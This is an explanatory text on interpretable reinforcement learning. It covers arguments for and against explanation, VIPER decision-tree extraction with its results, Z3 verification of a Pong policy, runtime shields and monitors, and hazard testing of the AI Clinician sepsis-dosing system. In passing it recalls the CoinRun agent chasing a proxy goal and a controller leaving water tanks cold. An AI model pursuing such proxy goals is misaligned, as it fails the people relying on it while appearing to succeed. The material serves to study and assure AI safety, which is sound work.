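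*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors alone choose well 75% of the time. A black box is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 40% of cases. An interpretable system is right 85% of the time, and they follow it in 80% of cases. If they follow good and bad advice equally often, they will choose well 81% of the time with the black box and 83% with the interpretable system. This advantage depends on doctors following the interpretable system more often, but in the sepsis experiments, explanations improved doctors' opinion of the advice and barely changed what they prescribed.

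### Is explanation only a means to something else?

*Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the idea that machine learning has a "black box problem". People want interpretable systems to achieve other goals, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and perhaps they should pursue those goals directly. The evidence on fairness supports this, since researchers find gaps between groups by comparing their results.

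However, explanation can still be the best available means to an end. CK, the Austrian customer whom a mobile operator turned down, needed to know the grounds for her credit assessment to contest it. Direct measurement also requires knowing what to measure, which is hard when an agent seems to succeed, as the CoinRun agent did until researchers moved the coin.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

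Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because we overestimate how transparent people are. For example, an applicant's clothes may influence a loan officer who sincerely gives another reason for the decision, yet nobody asks to inspect the officer's brain. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

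Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation. They think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give, which refer to beliefs and goals, instead of describing the inside of a network. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. In the language of beliefs and goals, the plane's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but an engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. They think it is reasonable to demand more of software because we can choose and change its design, which we can't do with a human brain. Another reason is that a fault in a policy is present in every copy of it,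 while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

Explaining an RL agent's behaviour by its beliefs and goals can also mislead. Saying that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin would have predicted its behaviour throughout training, but failed once someone moved the coin. Zerilli and colleagues are probably right about what a rejected loan applicant needs, but developers need more than an account of beliefs and goals.

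### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people need to understand important decisions but objects to explaining a black box afterwards. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simpler model used as the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original 10% of the time, and the reader may not know when.

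Even a surrogate that makes the same predictions as the original model may use different information. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, both correlated with race, to predict whether people will reoffend. A surrogate could reproduce many of its predictions using race. A judge relying on the surrogate would then conclude that race determined the prediction, although the original model never used it.

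Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, and argues that for structured data with meaningful features this often sacrifices little or no accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires over 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, is just as accurate. The simpler model also needs fewer inputs, so staff have fewer chances to enter something wrong. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

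Rudin's point about fidelity is strongest against surrogates that imitate an entire model. A counterfactual explanation is a much narrower claim, for example that a driver would have got a trip if they had refused fewer in the past. Such a claim can be completely true, and the company can check it by rerunning the policy.

It's also unclear which models count as readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Doctors can look up any recommendation in the AI Clinician's table without learning the reason for it. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from single predictions, while an RL agent makes long series of decisions, often from pixels. Experiments are needed to show whether a readable policy can do this as well as a neural network.

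### Fitting a decision tree to a neural policy

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely cited method for turning a neural policy into a decision tree. It works as follows:

1. Fit a tree to a record of the neural policy's actions, as for any surrogate policy.
2. Run the tree. It will make mistakes and reach situations that the neural policy never met. For each one, add the action that the neural policy would have taken to the record.
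3. Fit a new tree to the larger record, repeat the process many times, and keep the best tree.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER samples situations from the record in proportion to a weight:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The weight of a situation s is V*, the return from following the neural policy in s, minus the Q-value of the worst action. If the ball in Pong is far away and these values are 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.9 and −1, the weight is 1.9, so the second situation counts 19 times as much as the first.

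Bastani and colleagues reported these results:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Neural policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees achieved the highest possible score, and the fourth lost about 4%. The weights also kept the trees smaller. Without them, a perfect tree for Atari Pong needed 7,967 nodes. This tree used measurements such as the ball's position and speed instead of pixels. The measurements did not include the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have learned to copy the opponent, as some other Pong agents did.

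The larger problem is size. A person can trace any one action through a balanced tree with 769 nodes in about nine tests, but understanding the whole policy means reading hundreds of branches. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree's computations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER doesn't balance size and performance as well as possible.

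In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 simpler policies to neural ones, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. On simple control tasks, the simpler policies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, even the best methods of fitting produced policies that performed worse than the originals on average. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games.

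Kohler and colleagues compared the readability of policies without recruiting people. They rewrote each policy as a plain step-by-step program, then measured how long it took to choose an action and how much memory it used. Time approximates the effort of tracing one decision, and memory approximates the effort of reading the whole policy. These are sensible proxies, but a short, fast program can still use inputs that mean nothing to the reader.

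More recent results are also mixed. Qian and colleagues found that their decision trees kept between 45.6% and 102.7% of the original policy's return across three games. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, they fitted two simple models to the same neural policy:

| Model | Agreement with the neural policy | Return, as a share of the neural policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
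| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree had higher fidelity but performed far worse, presumably because it disagreed with the original at more important moments. The logistic regression earned nearly twice as much as the policy it was imitating, so it would be a good replacement for that policy, though a doubtful explanation of it. If developers deploy the simpler model, its fidelity to the old network no longer matters, because they can read the model that makes the decisions.

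### Proving that an agent never loses

A small decision tree also makes it easier to prove what a policy will do. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation covered by a precise statement, whereas testing checks only a sample of them.

Bastani and colleagues applied it to a simplified Pong without an opponent. The ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the game ends if the ball misses the 8-unit paddle at the bottom. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, and they wanted to prove that it would never lose.

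Playing forever is too long to check directly, so they broke the problem into repeating rounds. Each round starts with the ball in the upper half, moving down. If the paddle always sends it back up, the ball returns to the upper half and another round can begin. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for a round. The statement to prove is

$$\Bigl(s_0 \in Y_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t\Bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t$$

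Y₀ is the set of possible starting situations. φ_t means that step t follows the rules of the game and the tree, and ψ_t means that the ball is moving up at step t. The formula means that wherever a round starts, the ball will be moving up again within 40 steps.

The game and the tree both follow simple linear rules, so a standard program called Z3 can search for a starting situation in which the tree loses. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a branch at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in this situation. Z3 then found no counterexample, which proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

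The proof revealed a fault that testing had missed. The original neural policy did not have this fault, so converting it into a tree had apparently introduced it. The researchers could not rule out other faults in the neural policy, so they had to choose between the unverified neural policy and a repaired tree with a guarantee.

This method also needs exact rules for the environment. Bastani and colleagues did not have them for Atari Pong, so they could prove only a weaker property: how far the measurements could change before the tree chose a different action. The proof took under three seconds for each of five situations. An existing tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues caution that such comparisons partly reflect differences between the verification programs.

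### Blocking unsafe actions as they happen

A runtime shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would break a safety rule. It can do this without anyone understanding the policy. The extra branch in simplified Pong does much the same thing from inside the policy.

The hot-water controller left a tank lukewarm for 19 days. A shield could have made it heat the tank whenever three days had passed without the water reaching 60°C, however much energy the agent expected to save by waiting. But if a faulty sensor had reported 61°C, the shield would have done nothing unless it had a separate sensor. The Boeing system had the same weakness.

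*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes runtime monitors, which detect violations of safety rules. Researchers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and gripping the right spot, for a robotic arm that captures space debris. The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. The tests showed that some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of real hardware. The same report calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

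### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

Nobody has an exact model of a patient with sepsis, so nobody can prove that a dosing policy is safe. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazards, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose each one.

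| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

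The original AI Clinician chose three of the hazards significantly less often than doctors did. For the third row of the table, the difference was not significant. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, the totals were:

| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 0 |
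| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 90 |

The retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than doctors and 6% fewer than the original system. Festor and colleagues conclude that it became safer without a significant loss of performance. They expected a lower value because the new reward subtracts penalties. But all these values are estimates from old records. If the scale still ends at 100, as it did for the original system, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, which is hard to believe.

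The retrained system still made 18,929 hazardous decisions. A shield could block all of them, but some might be correct. For example, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure above normal after a certain type of brain haemorrhage. The records probably also included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat.

Festor and colleagues applied a feature importance method to the doctors' decisions. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients who were less ill in other ways, so the doctors may have tolerated it on purpose. Counting hazards could not separate mistakes from sound exceptions, because that required knowing the doctors' reasons, which the data didn't contain.

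### Which reasons do the alternatives meet?

| Alternative | User deciding when to rely on the agent | Person affected who wants fair treatment | Court or regulator | Developer looking for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing outcomes and hazards | Meets it for common situations with enough results | Partly meets it by revealing gaps between groups | Partly meets it with evidence of safety | Partly meets it by revealing failures, but not their causes |
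| Formal verification | Partly meets it, for the property proved | Leaves it untouched unless the property concerns fairness | Partly meets it with proof of specific requirements | Partly meets it by finding counterexamples |
| Runtime shield | Partly meets it by preventing known dangers | Leaves it untouched unless a rule concerns fairness | Partly meets it by enforcing safety rules | Leaves it untouched, since the policy keeps its fault |
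| Readable policy | Partly meets it if the user can follow the rules | Partly meets it by showing the grounds for a decision | Meets the need for an account if the policy is small and its inputs are meaningful | Partly meets it by showing what the agent learned, but not why |

A readable policy is the only alternative in the table that accounts for individual decisions. For some purposes, nothing else will do.

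Test results alone don't give people what they need to contest a decision. If a credit model is right 95% of the time, CK still doesn't know whether it was wrong about her. The company could find out which facts counted against her without using a readable model, but it would still be explaining her case.

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unusual. Suppose an agent recommends a high dose of vasopressor for someone with a brain haemorrhage whose blood pressure is already high. The dose might be right, but if the agent had no information about the haemorrhage, it can't have based the dose on it. The doctor should give the recommendation little weight, even if the agent has an excellent record with other patients.

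After an accident, investigators want to know what caused that particular event. A test might show that the hot-water controller usually heats the tank in time, but finding out whether a faulty sensor or a low penalty kept the tank cold for those 19 days requires an account of those particular evenings.

Finally, developers can test for a danger, prove it absent or block it only if someone has thought of it. An unforeseen danger may first appear as a single strange decision. Developers then have to work out what caused that decision before they can write a test or rule to prevent another.
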